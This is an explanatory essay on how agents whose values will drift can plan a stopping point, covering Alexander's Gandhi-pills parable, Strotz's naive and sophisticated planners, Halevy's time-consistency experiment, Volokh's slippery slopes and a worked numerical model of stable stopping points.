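# Binding oneself to a stopping point when one's values will change

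## The problem and its terms: the case of Gandhi's pills

People often take steps that change what they will later want. In an example from Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), someone who values independence may join a police force knowing that new officers tend to adopt their colleagues' more conformist values. Decision theorists, economists and philosophers have asked how such a person should plan. The question is hardest when the steps come in a series, and each one looks attractive when it arrives but also changes the values by which the person will judge the next. The best plan may be to take some of the steps and then stop, but by the planned stopping point the person may no longer want to stop.

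*Value drift* is a gradual change in what an agent cares about, as opposed to what it believes. The *earlier self* and the *later self* are the same agent before and after some drift, each with its own ranking of outcomes. The *stopping point* is the last step the agent plans to take.

### Five pills, and then five more

The blogger Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, gave the problem a compact form. He started from an older puzzle, which erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, had told about a single pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi. Gandhi refuses it, because he does not want his future self to do things that he now abhors. (The murder pill goes back to Yudkowsky (2008), writing on whether an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its goals.)

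Alexander then considers a weaker pill, which comes with $1 million and lowers Gandhi's reluctance to murder by one percentage point. At 99%, Gandhi is still a pacifist whose behavior is hard to distinguish from the original's, and he can give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. So he takes the first pill. On reflection, he might decide to take five, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be certain he will keep acting as a pacifist.

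But it is the Gandhi at 95%, not the original, who decides about the sixth pill. He minds violence slightly less, and although he still has no wish to become a murderer, 90% does not look like a disaster to him. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself five points more murderous, and no further. Original Gandhi aims for 95%, the man at 95% aims for 90%, and so on until he is killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi. Each version acts on his own preferences, and together they produce the outcome that original Gandhi had turned down a million dollars to avoid.

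Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The plan an agent ranks best today is not the one the agent will rank best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Gandhi knew exactly what the pills would do. His mistake, if he made one, was to rely on a *first-order calculation*, which weighs the direct gains and harms of each step by present values, as if those values would govern every later choice. By that calculation, a million dollars outweighs one point of pacifism five times in a row, but this ignores how each pill changes his judgment of the next one.

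Alexander finds it odd to conclude that Gandhi should refuse even the first pill, since that means turning down a nearly free million dollars. He suggests that Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five. If Gandhi doubts that he would keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. This is *precommitment*, acting now to remove a later option or attach a penalty to it. The *bond* is the means of precommitting, such as a forfeit, a locked account, or a third party with authority.

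The friend's threat can work because the pills weaken only one of Gandhi's values. At 95% he is as fond of his possessions as he ever was, so he still minds losing them even though he no longer minds losing another five points. The oath is less certain to work, because it holds only as far as the man at 95% minds breaking oaths. If he does not mind, it adds little to a bare intention. Alexander also notes that the man at 95% would gladly use the same device to fix a boundary of his own at 90%. Original Gandhi's boundary holds because he reaches the friend first, which leaves open whether his boundary should be the one that holds.

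Alexander describes the limit of five pills as a *Schelling point*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an option that stands out, so that separate choosers settle on it without arranging it beforehand. Here the choosers are Gandhi's successive selves. When an agent uses such a point as a boundary, it becomes a *Schelling fence*. The section on rules and resolve covers how well a fence holds when there is no penalty for crossing it.

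### Strotz's two strategies

Economists had studied a related problem more than fifty years earlier. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and weights each future date by how far off it is. As time passes, those dates get closer and their weights change, so when he reconsiders his plan he may prefer a different one.

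Strotz showed that the consumer is sure to keep to his first plan only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Such a consumer gives 1958 the same importance relative to 1957 whether he judges it in 1956 or in 1957, so he has no reason to revise the plan. Under other patterns of discounting, he will generally overturn his plans, even if all his forecasts of his means and desires are correct.

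On Strotz's account, a consumer who fails to notice the conflict will typically be a spendthrift. Later writers call such a consumer a *naive agent*, one who plans by present values and does not foresee that later selves will depart from the plan. Every man in Alexander's story is naive in this sense, since each aims for a level five points down and expects to stay there. Naivety does not always do damage. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a naive planner and a far-sighted one make the same plan and never revise it, but Gandhi's case does not meet them.

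For the consumer who does notice, Strotz described two strategies. One is precommitment, either by permanently ruling out the later choice or by "contriving a penalty for his future self". His paper opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and survive, has his crew tie him up. If he begs for release, he tells them, "you must tighten and add to my bonds". In one of Strotz's everyday examples, he took his own annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned. He expected people to regret their precommitments later, at least for a while, because someone who never wanted to break one would not have needed it.

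Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will arise, so they will give something up to keep their options open. Gandhi also loses flexibility by binding himself. Once his friend has the possessions and the instructions, he cannot easily change the limit, even for a reason that his original self would have accepted.

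Strotz's other strategy was consistent planning. The consumer rules out the plans he knows he will not carry out and looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". An agent that plans this way, foreseeing what its later selves will choose, is a *sophisticated agent*. Its best plan depends on what its later selves are like. If all the later Gandhis are naive, they will not follow "take five and stop". The only plans left are "take none" and "take them all", so a sophisticated original Gandhi takes none.

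If the later Gandhis are also sophisticated, the list gets longer, because some of them will stop of their own accord. A *stable point* is one where the self that reaches it prefers stopping to whatever would follow from one more step. Suppose the offers run out at zero and Alexander's five-point rule holds exactly. A man at 6% will refuse the next pill because he can see that it leads all the way to zero, one point further than he can accept. A man at 12% will refuse because the next stable point below him is 6%, and the same reasoning gives a stable point every six points up to 96%. The original Gandhi can then take four pills and stop there without binding himself, earning only $1 million less than under his first plan. This result requires foresight at every step and a rule that holds exactly, which is a lot to expect of someone whose values are changing.

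Gandhi also differs from Strotz's consumer, whose ranking changes over time whatever he does. Gandhi's ranking changes only when he takes a pill, so he can avoid the problem entirely by never starting. If he does start, he chooses how far his values drift.

### Keeping to a plan without a bond

Strotz held that it is not rational to follow an old plan merely because it once looked best, if another plan looks best now. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen disagree. According to Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), they hold that adopting a plan can affect what it is rational to do later, even when it changes none of the payoffs. *Resolute choice* means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, with no outside penalty for dropping it. A resolute Gandhi at 95% declines the sixth pill, even though he wants it and would face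 no penalty for taking it.

Resolve is attractive because it is free and doesn't require a friend's help. But Pettigrew objects that a strict version would forbid a person from ever forming new preferences and acting on them. Someone who adopted a plan for their whole life at twenty would have to follow it to the end, and it is unclear why past preferences should bind a person so tightly. The objection is stronger for drift than for a brief lapse, because a person whose values have drifted may hold the new ones permanently.

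### What value drift is not

Several other things can lead a person to abandon a plan, and they call for different treatment. The most common is learning a new fact. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, use themselves as an example. They might come to want to write a philosophy book after learning that the literature lacks an introduction to some subject, but the underlying wish to fill a gap was there all along. They contrast this with cases in which what a person wants changes fundamentally, and new information about an existing want doesn't explain the change. A rough test is whether the earlier self, if told everything the later self knows, would agree with the later choice. Suppose Gandhi discovers after five pills that his charity saves ten times as many lives per dollar as he had believed. The original Gandhi might well have wanted a sixth pill on those terms, in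 which case a bond that prevents it serves neither him nor the later Gandhi.

Some economists have held that all apparent changes of preference are of this shallow kind. Pettigrew's example is a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, but at both ages prefers whatever gives the most physical pleasure. He doubts that the account applies to someone who becomes a parent and starts to put the child before everything else, since it is hard to name one constant desire that both lives would serve. Gandhi's change is deeper, because the pill, as Alexander describes it, alters how much he minds killing without teaching him anything, whereas real agents are not told which kind of change they face.

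Drift also differs from losing the power to choose. Alexander gives the example of a people who let their government monitor every call and every public place. After a military coup, they still wanted to rebel but could not organise in secret. Gandhi at 95%, by contrast, could stop but does not want to. Precommitment deliberately takes power away from a later self to make up for that self's lack of desire to stop.

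Not every ruinous series of small steps involves a change of values. Andreou's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wired to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. His preferences form a cycle that stays the same from the first week to the last, so he has no conflict with a later self. He needs a sensible way to choose when no setting is best by his own preferences.

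Passing temptation is the most closely related problem. In Pettigrew's example, at one o'clock he would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer none, and would least like thirty. Once he has logged on, he prefers thirty minutes to five. By 1:31 he is off the site and his original ranking has returned. A sophisticated agent foresees this and does not log on. If he can install an app at 12:59 that cuts him off after five minutes, he can have his five minutes, though he bears the cost of the app.

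Alexander describes much the same process in his own gaming. He means to stop playing a computer game at midnight, grants himself ten more minutes, does so again at 12:10, and is still playing at sunrise. His resolve gives way gradually, as Gandhi's does, but the two cases end differently. The player is miserable at work the next day and agrees with his original plan, whereas Gandhi at the bottom of the slope may regret nothing. Pettigrew suggests that people may side so readily with the earlier self in cases of temptation because the old preferences return. That reason doesn't apply when the change in values lasts.

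The following sections are about drift, but much of their evidence comes from temptation, which is far easier to study. Temptation comes and goes within hours or months, so a researcher can question the same person before, during and after it. It is also so common that banks sell protection against it. Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* describes the Christmas saving plan, which commits a customer to weekly deposits until a date in November. Such evidence is useful for judging whether a bond will hold someone who wants to break it. It is much less useful for judging whether the bond ought to hold, because the saver is usually glad of it by December and a drifted self may never be. The later sections also consider learning, where a bond might stop someone from acting on a discovery, and loss of power, which an agent can arrange on purpose.

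### Four courses

An agent at the top of such a slope can decline to start. Gandhi then keeps all of his pacifism but forgoes even the first million, though the pill that earns it would hardly have changed him. He can start with a bond, which lets him take the five pills he wants but requires him to post the bond and give up his freedom to revise the limit. This is worth doing only if he still ends up better off than if he had not started. He can start and rely on resolve, which requires nothing in advance, but the whole plan then depends on a man who would rather have the sixth pill. Or he can start and let his later selves decide. If they are naive, he ends up killing people in Delhi. If they are far-sighted, he may end up at a stable point not far from where he meant to stop. Letting later selves decide is also the natural choice for anyone who suspects that they might have better values.

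## Checking whether a change of values will overturn the plan

An agent who expects their values to change should first find out whether the change will affect the plan. Often it won't, and then a bond has drawbacks without protecting anything.

### What a plan has to survive

A plan is dynamically consistent if, at every later date, the ranking the agent then holds still puts the rest of the plan first among the options that remain. An agent may come to regret an earlier step, or to want something that is no longer available, and still carry out what is left of the plan. (The condition assumes that some option does come first, which is not true of the self-torturer and his cyclical preferences.)

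Suppose a woman plans to retire to the coast. She values the coast at 9, the city at 6 and her home village at 2. The plan fails if she comes to value the city or the village more than the coast. If by retirement she cares ten times as much about where she lives, the values become 90, 60 and 20, and she still moves to the coast. She also moves there if she has become less particular and the values are 5, 4 and 3. If the values are 9, 2 and 6, the city and the village have swapped ranks, which would matter only if she couldn't find a house by the sea.

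Selden and Wei give a general version for someone dividing a sum of money over three periods. One utility function ranks the options in the first period, and another ranks whatever is left in the second. The person's tastes have changed if, after some first-period choice, the two functions rank the remaining options differently. Plans are consistent at all prices and all levels of wealth exactly when tastes have not changed in this sense. This standard is more demanding than necessary for an agent with one known set of options, who only needs the top option to stay on top.

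The increasing function has to apply to the value of the whole plan. Suppose one plan gives 4 units of satisfaction on each of two days, and another gives 9 on the first day and none on the second. The uneven plan has the higher total, 9 to 8, and it still ranks higher if the agent takes the square root of each total. But if she takes the square root of each day's satisfaction and then adds, the even plan ranks higher, 4 to 3. So someone who comes to feel great pleasures less keenly may overturn an old plan, even though she still ranks her options for any single day the same way.

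Gandhi's pills are dangerous because they weaken only one of his values, which changes how much pacifism he will trade for a million dollars. A pill that weakened all his values equally would not have overturned his plan.

### Weighting by distance from the present

A plan can also fail when the agent's character has not changed at all. Strotz supposed that a consumer at date τ judges a path of consumption C by the formula

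Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. The formula adds up the weighted satisfactions from the start of the period to its end, T.

The date t also appears inside u because people can care about a date for two different reasons. Strotz's example is drinking champagne next September 26. He might give that pleasure a certain weight because the day is some months off, and the weight will probably grow as the day approaches. Or he might value it because September 26 is his birthday. Only weighting by distance can make him want to change his plan, since September 26 is his birthday whenever he thinks about it.

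To see why the discount rate must be constant, let *a* be the weight on something one day away and *b* the weight on something two days away. On Monday, Wednesday's weight is *b*/*a* times Tuesday's. On Tuesday, it is *a* times Tuesday's, because the present has a weight of 1. The two ratios agree only if *b* = *a*². The same argument gives *a*³ for three days, and so on, so the weight must shrink by the same factor with each day of delay. Strotz reached this result in continuous time. The best plan spreads consumption so that a little more would add the same weighted satisfaction at every date. As the present moves forward, that plan stays best only if the weights on all the remaining dates change in the same proportion. This requires the weight at delay t to be λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

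The size of the constant doesn't matter. Someone who cares half as much about each day as about the day before is extremely impatient but never revises a plan.

Suppose someone gives full weight to today and the same weight of 0.7 to every later day. He can have a reward worth 8 on one day or one worth 10 on the next. A day ahead, he values them at 5.6 and 7, so he plans to wait. On the day itself, he values them at 8 and 7, so he takes the 8. If he had instead discounted by 0.7 for each day of delay, he would have compared 5.6 with 4.9 a day ahead and chosen the 8 from the start.

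This is a simple case of what economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the present gets extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals reverse their preferences in this way as a small reward gets closer. Strotz held that anyone who thinks a constant discount rate is realistic needs a reason, and he offered one. But he didn't think it obviously irrational for a person's preferences to conflict over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account.

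### Values that change with age

In Strotz's formula, only the weight λ changes as time passes. The satisfaction function u is the same whenever the consumer evaluates it. It can still allow for different pleasures at different ages, so a twenty-year-old who expects to love steam trains at ninety can save for them, and at ninety he will be glad he did.

The conflict comes when u depends on the age of the person judging. Suppose a woman of forty plans to give her savings to charity at seventy. She values the gift at 10 and a boat at 6. By seventy she values the gift at 5 and the boat at 7, so she buys the boat. She may have known at forty how much she would enjoy the boat and still ranked the gift higher. Discounting does not cause this reversal, because both options fall on the same date.

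Patience can change with age too. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, let a saver have a separate set of weights on future periods at every age. With three periods, the saver's plan is consistent only if the first self's weight on the last period equals its weight on the middle period multiplied by the middle self's weight on the last. Suppose the first self discounts by 0.9 per period and the middle self by 0.6. The first self values 8 in the middle period at 7.2 and 10 in the last at 8.1, so it plans to wait. When the middle period arrives, the saver values the later 10 at only 6 and takes the 8.

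The plan fails even though each of these selves discounts at a constant rate. Strotz's guarantee applies only to people whose rate stays the same throughout their lives.

### Values that the choice itself changes

Peter Hammond (1976), in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*, described a potential addict who can try a drug or leave it alone and, if he tries it, can then stop or carry on. At the outset he ranks trying the drug and then stopping first, never trying it second and addiction last. Once he has tried the drug, he ranks addiction first.

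"Try it and stop" is therefore the best plan at the start, but it fails the condition once he has tried the drug. By then he can no longer choose never to try it, and he prefers carrying on to stopping. If he is naive, he ends up with the outcome he originally ranked last. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that trying the drug leads to addiction and leaves it alone, which is his second choice. His later preference for carrying on would do him no harm if he never tried the drug, so he has to check what he will want after each step he might take. This is why Selden and Wei's definition counts tastes as changed if the rankings differ after even one possible first choice.

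A choice that changes a person's values does not always create a conflict. Someone who takes up the piano may find that practising makes her want to play more. If she wanted that when she started, the change does not overturn her plan.

*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) uses a person's ranking of sets of future options, rather than his forecast, to find out whether he expects to abandon a plan. Before trying the drug, the potential addict could rank three situations: being able only to stop afterwards, being able only to carry on, and being able to do either. If he expects to carry on, he will see no difference between having both options and being able only to carry on, and he will prefer being able only to stop. If he trusts himself to stop, he will see no difference between having both options and being able only to stop. His ranking reveals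 what he expects, but he could be wrong, and testing that requires watching his later choices as well.

An agent may want to remove an option even if their values won't change. Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of a consumer who prefers savings he can't touch to savings he can spend at once. On Strotz's account, his later self would want to spend the money, so locking it away serves his earlier self against the later one's wishes. But the consumer might rank the outcomes the same way throughout, with locked savings first, spending accessible savings second, and resisting the urge to spend them last because resisting is so unpleasant. On this reading, the lock benefits him at every date. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of observed choices can distinguish Strotz's model from a model of temptation built to approximate it. A check for drift therefore needs evidence about why the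 agent will want to leave the plan, beyond their willingness to be bound to it.

### Separating drift from impatience

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, found a way to separate changes in the agent from a fixed habit of discounting by distance. The idea is easiest to see with three questions about 8 on one day against 10 on the next:

- On Monday: 8 on Monday or 10 on Tuesday?
- On Monday: 8 on Friday or 10 on Saturday?
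- On Friday: 8 on Friday or 10 on Saturday?

A person is *stationary* if the answer they give on Monday about Monday matches the answer they give on Monday about Friday, so delaying both rewards equally makes no difference. A person is *time consistent* if Monday's answer about Friday matches the answer they give when Friday comes. A person is *time invariant* if Monday's answer about Monday matches Friday's answer about Friday, so they answer "now or tomorrow?" the same way whenever it comes up. If any two of these matches hold, all three answers are the same, so the third match holds too. Halevy proves this for any amounts and delays.

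The man who weights everything after today at 0.7 takes the 8 on Monday and plans to wait on Friday, but takes the 8 when Friday comes. He is time invariant, but neither stationary nor time consistent. Suppose the saver's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.6 between Monday and Friday. On Monday he chooses to wait, both that day and on Friday, but when Friday comes he takes the 8. He is stationary, but neither time invariant nor time consistent.

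Value drift is a failure of time invariance, because on Friday the person no longer judges "now or tomorrow?" as they did on Monday. By Halevy's theorem, someone whose preferences are stationary but drift in this way can't be time consistent. But time invariance can also fail harmlessly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of wanting wine on day 10 in particular. This preference violates stationarity, but the earlier and later selves agree about day 10, as Strotz and his later self would agree about the birthday champagne. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

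Most earlier experimenters assumed time invariance. They asked people about near and distant rewards on a single day and inferred from the answers who would abandon a plan. Halevy questioned first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia twice. In the opening week, they chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made the same choices for payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again between money that day and money the following week. Halevy recorded the amount at which each student switched to waiting. A coin toss determined whether the early or the late decision about week four would count, so students had a reason to take both seriously. Halevy paid a few students in each class on the $100 scale and the rest according to parallel choices involving about $10.

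After exclusions, 117 students had usable answers to all the $100 questions.

| Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 41 |
| no | yes | no | 12 |
| yes | no | no | 25 |
| no | no | yes | 15 |
| no | no | no | 24 |

Of the 61 students who were inconsistent, only 12 fitted the usual explanation, that people apply a fixed rule that discounts payments by how far away in time they are, and only 3 of those 12 favoured the present. Another 25 were stationary, so questions asked on a single day would not have shown that they were going to change their minds. Halevy's strict count includes differences of $1 in switching amounts, and ignoring them raises the number of consistent students from 56 to 70.

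Halevy ran a second version in 2013, partly to check that students hadn't matched their answers to hedge against the coin toss. For the second part, Halevy paid the 59 students in the analysis based only on their later choices, and they didn't know in advance what that part would involve. The pattern was similar, with 12 students stationary but inconsistent and 6 time invariant but inconsistent.

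It is less clear that the students' values had changed. In the first version, 25 students took every immediate $100 payment in the opening week or in week four, and only 4 of them were time invariant. A student who is short of cash that week will be impatient without caring any less about the future. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015), a field experiment, similarly warns that when people are short of cash, a failure of stationarity or of time consistency alone does not establish that they discount hyperbolically. Without Halevy's 25 impatient students, 41 inconsistent students remain, 15 of whom were stationary. Some of those 15 may have become less patient, but the experiment can't rule out other changes in their circumstances. It shows more firmly that a person's answers on one day are a poor guide to whether they will keep a plan.

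### When foresight makes no difference

Foreseeing that a plan will certainly fail may not change what the agent should do now. In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak showed that naive and sophisticated savers behave identically if their satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what they spend.

Suppose a saver has 100 to spend over three periods and weights everything after the present at 0.7. With logarithmic satisfaction, the best plan spends in proportion to the weights, which gives 41.7 now and 29.2 in each later period. When the second period arrives, its weight is 1 and the last period's is 0.7, so he spends 34.3 and leaves 24.0. A sophisticated saver, who foresees this, still spends 41.7 at the start. His later self will spend about 59% of whatever he saves. The logarithm of 59% of his savings is the logarithm of his savings plus a fixed number, and the same is true of the remaining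 41%. The later self's split therefore lowers the value of every level of saving by the same amount, so the best level doesn't change.

An observer could also mistake these two savers for a third whose values never change. Someone who gave the three periods weights of 1, 0.82 and 0.58 at every date would spend the same amounts and never revise the plan. Selden and Wei call such plans "effectively consistent" and show that they can arise with other kinds of utility too.

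Groneck and colleagues extended Pollak's result to a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly a saver prefers to spend evenly over time. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. When θ is above 1, the sophisticated saver saves a larger share of wealth than the naive one, and when θ is below 1, a smaller share. The gap is tiny in the three-period example, where at θ = 2 the naive saver spends 37.4 in the first period and the sophisticated one spends 37.3. Groneck and colleagues find that the gap can be large over a whole life for plausible values of θ.

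The direction of the gap depends only on θ, not on how the saver discounts, so the result also covers people whose patience changes with age. The result doesn't hold when savers have uncertain wages or can't borrow. The share a later self spends then depends on how much money it receives, so a sophisticated saver can influence that share by leaving more or less.

The equivalence is also limited to people deciding how much to spend. A potential addict is deciding whether to start, and foresight reverses his decision. An agent who foresees the trouble and adjusts to it may still do badly. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, reports that under hyperbolic discounting there are plans that all of a sophisticated agent's selves would judge better than the one the agent follows.

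### Laws that change the voters

A group's choices can change its values, much as the potential addict's can. The law professor Eugene Volokh examined how this happens in politics in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He takes the position of someone who likes law A but would hate law B, and who worries that passing A will make others more likely to pass B.

In what he calls an attitude-altering slippery slope, A changes people's opinions about B. Many voters have little time to study an issue, so they treat the existence of a law as a sign that its justification is sound. Suppose a city installs cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some residents will conclude only that the government is entitled to photograph people who are breaking traffic laws, but others will conclude that it is entitled to record anything people do in public, and will be readier to accept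 cameras on every street. This broader lesson may become easier to draw as people forget the original debate. If opinion on street cameras is already almost evenly divided, the city could end up with a policy that the original majority opposed after only a few people draw that lesson.

Volokh suggests that such slopes are more likely when many people have no strong views, voters are pragmatic and trust the legal system, and the question seems to need an expert. He describes these as unproven conjectures.

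Volokh's best example is *Baker v. State*, in which the Vermont Supreme Court held that same-sex couples were entitled to all or most of the benefits of marriage. Part of the court's stated reasoning was that the legislature had already allowed same-sex couples to adopt, banned discrimination based on sexual orientation, and increased penalties for hate crimes. People had earlier dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that a hate crime law would lead to acceptance of gay marriage. The case is good evidence that earlier laws can be used to justify later ones, but weaker evidence that they caused the result. Volokh accepts that the court might have ruled the same way without the earlier laws, and that many people think the slippage was good.

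These changes of attitude are also hard to classify. A voter who takes a law as evidence of what is right may have learned something, while one who has simply grown used to the cameras has drifted, but both changes have the same effect on the next vote.

Some political slippery slopes involve no change of values. Volokh considers six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. A register would make confiscation easier by telling the police which houses to search, and it might also give them the legal grounds to search. People who had always wanted confiscation but thought it too difficult to carry out could then support it. Someone checking whether a first step will lead to a second therefore has to ask how the first will affect the difficulty of the second, as well as people's attitudes.

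Voters who foresee that one law will lead to another they oppose may reject the first, even if they would like it on its own, just as a sophisticated potential addict refuses a drug he would like to try once. Volokh calls the lost benefit the slippery slope inefficiency. He suggests that a constitutional right can reduce it by making the second law impossible to pass, so that people who like the first can safely vote for it.

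## Calculating where to stop

Someone who finds that drift will overturn a plan still has to decide how many steps to take. We can't work out the answer for Gandhi from Alexander's story, because it leaves out how much each version of Gandhi gains or loses by going further. The model below assigns numbers to those gains and losses. It is an invented illustration, not one from the literature.

### A model of the pills

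Suppose Gandhi can take up to 100 pills, one at a time. Each pays him $1 million, which counts as 1 unit of value. He also cares about the harm that a less pacifist Gandhi will do, which grows with the square of the number of pills. To the original Gandhi, ending at x pills is worth x − x²/10.

Under this formula, the first pill adds 0.1 of harm, the fifth adds 0.9 and the sixth adds 1.1. Each pill pays 1, so by a first-order calculation he should take five, which are worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to him. Ten pills are worth 0, the same as none, and all 100 are worth −900.

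The pills also weaken his concern about harm. A self that has taken m pills values ending at x as

V_m(x) = x − w(m) · x²/10, where w(m) = 1 − d · m, and never less than 0.

Here w(m) is the weight he still gives to harm, and d is the drift per pill. If d is 0.07, he gives harm 93% of its original weight after one pill, 65% after five and none at all from the fifteenth pill on. Money keeps its value throughout, so these pills, like Alexander's, weaken only one of his values. Every self cares only about where the series ends, and every self knows d exactly. (The next section drops that last assumption.)

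### How much drift starts a slide

A naive Gandhi who has taken m pills plans as if his present values would last. One more pill would add 1 in money and (2m + 1)/10 in harm, because (m + 1)² − m² = 2m + 1. He takes it if the weighted harm is less than the money:

w(m) · (2m + 1)/10 < 1.

With d = 0.01, he still gives harm 95% of its original weight after five pills. The sixth pill's harm counts as 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so he refuses it and stops where he had planned.

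With d = 0.04, Gandhi counts the sixth pill's harm as 0.88 and the seventh's as 0.988, so he takes both. He counts the eighth's as 1.08, so he stops at seven. By his original values, seven pills are worth 2.1, which is 0.4 less than he would have gained without the drift.

With d = 0.07, the harm of the next pill counts for at most 0.765, at the eighth pill. After that, his concern shrinks faster than the harm grows. He takes all 100 pills, an outcome the original Gandhi values at −900. By then he no longer minds harm and values his position at 100. The comparisons here use the original Gandhi's values, and a later section covers whose values should decide.

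So a small drift per step need not start a slide. The total that each self would most like to reach is 5/w(m), which is 5 at the start and rises with every pill. With d = 0.04, this target is about 5.2 after one pill and 6.9 after seven, so he has reached it by the seventh pill. With d = 0.07, it is 7.7 after five pills, 9.8 after seven and 13.5 after nine, and he never reaches it.

If he could take any fraction of a pill, he would stop on reaching his target, which happens when m = 5/(1 − dm). Rearranged, this is dm² − m + 5 = 0, and its solutions are

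m = (1 ± √(1 − 20d)) / 2d.

There is a solution only if 20d is no more than 1, so he has nowhere to stop if d is above 0.05. If d is below 0.05, he stops at the smaller solution, which he reaches first. If he can take only whole pills, the threshold is slightly higher, at d = 1/19, or about 0.053.

The outcome changes abruptly at the break. With divisible pills and d = 0.05, the naive Gandhi stops at ten pills, an outcome the original Gandhi values at 0. With slightly more drift, he goes on to take 100. Up to the break, naivety never leaves him worse off than refusing the first pill would have, and he always stops with at least half of his original concern about harm.

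Even below the break, Gandhi's stopping point holds only if he isn't pushed too far past it. With d = 0.04, he will refuse the next pill if he has taken between 7 and 18 whole pills, but if he has taken 19, he will take all the rest. So if someone slipped him two or three extra pills after his seventh, he would still stop, but after twelve extra he would go on to take the remainder.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, however many pills Gandhi has taken, he is willing to take five more, so each pill moves his stopping point one pill further. Under that assumption, a naive agent is certain to keep sliding. Someone worried about a real series of steps would want to know how far each step moves the stopping point, because the agent may be able to reach it if it moves more slowly than he does.

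*Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences* (Chesterley, 2015) describes a similar divergence in a model of saving, where consumers find present spending less tempting the more they save. Saving makes them value the future more, which makes further saving worthwhile, and spending likewise reinforces itself by making them care less about future costs. Differences between consumers can trap them on opposite paths, and for some it is best to spend everything they have. All of them take account of how they will behave later, so foresight alone doesn't rule out a slide if the agent has no objection to where it leads.

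### Working backwards from the last pill

The original Gandhi does object. Suppose that d is 0.07, that he has no bond, and that he and all his later selves foresee one another's choices. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) describes the usual method for such an agent, which is called backward induction. The agent starts with the last decision and works out what the self who faces it would do. The agent then moves back one decision, treats the later choice as fixed, and works out what that earlier self would do, and so on back to the present.

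Each of Gandhi's selves has a simple comparison to make. If he takes one more pill, he will end up at the next stable point above him. Call this point s. Going on would bring him s − m in money and (s² − m²)/10 in harm. Dividing both by s − m shows that he goes on if

w(m) · (m + s)/10 < 1.

A man who has taken 100 pills stops because there are none left, so 100 is a stable point. A man who has taken 14 to 99 pills goes on to 100. At 14, he gives harm only 2% of its original weight, so ending at 100 is worth 80 to him and stopping at 14 is worth about 13.6.

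The man at 13 gives harm 9% of its original weight. To him, ending at 100 is worth only 10, while stopping at 13 is worth about 11.5. He stops, so 13 is also a stable point.

Everyone from 12 down to 8 now knows that one more pill leads to 13 and is content with that. The man at 7 values 13 at 4.38 and his present position at 4.50, so he stops too. Everyone below him is happy to go on to 7, including the original Gandhi, who values 7 at 2.1 and refusing the first pill at 0.

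After seven pills, the man would like an eighth if he could be sure of stopping there, because he values eight at 4.74. He refuses it because, once he had taken it, he would carry on to 13.

| Course, with d = 0.07 | Pills taken | Worth to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|---|
| Start naively, with no bond | 100 | −900 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Start with foresight but no bond | 7 | 2.1 |
| Start with a perfect bond at five | 5 | 2.5 |

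Most of the benefit comes from foresight. A bond adds only another 0.4, or $400,000, so it isn't worth having if arranging it would cost Gandhi more than that. Foresight can't leave the original Gandhi worse off than never starting, because he makes the first choice and can refuse. At the two lower rates of drift, foresight makes no difference. The naive and the far-sighted Gandhi both stop at five when d = 0.01 and at seven when d = 0.04.

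The best stopping point can differ from the first-order answer because each pill also changes who decides about the next one. In a first-order calculation, the first pill is worth 0.9, a million dollars minus a little harm. But taking it leaves the decision about the second pill to a Gandhi who minds harm less, and he will leave the third to one who minds it less still. If the original Gandhi starts, he ends up wherever his later selves stop. Without a bond, he can stop at five only if the Gandhi who has taken five pills will stop there, and with d = 0.07 that Gandhi prefers to go on to seven. A perfect bond lets the original Gandhi choose the end point himself, so the best stopping point is then the same as the first-order answer, five.

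### Stable points in politics

The man at 7 would prefer any total from 8 to 12, and 10 most of all. He stays at 7 because he couldn't stop at any of those totals.

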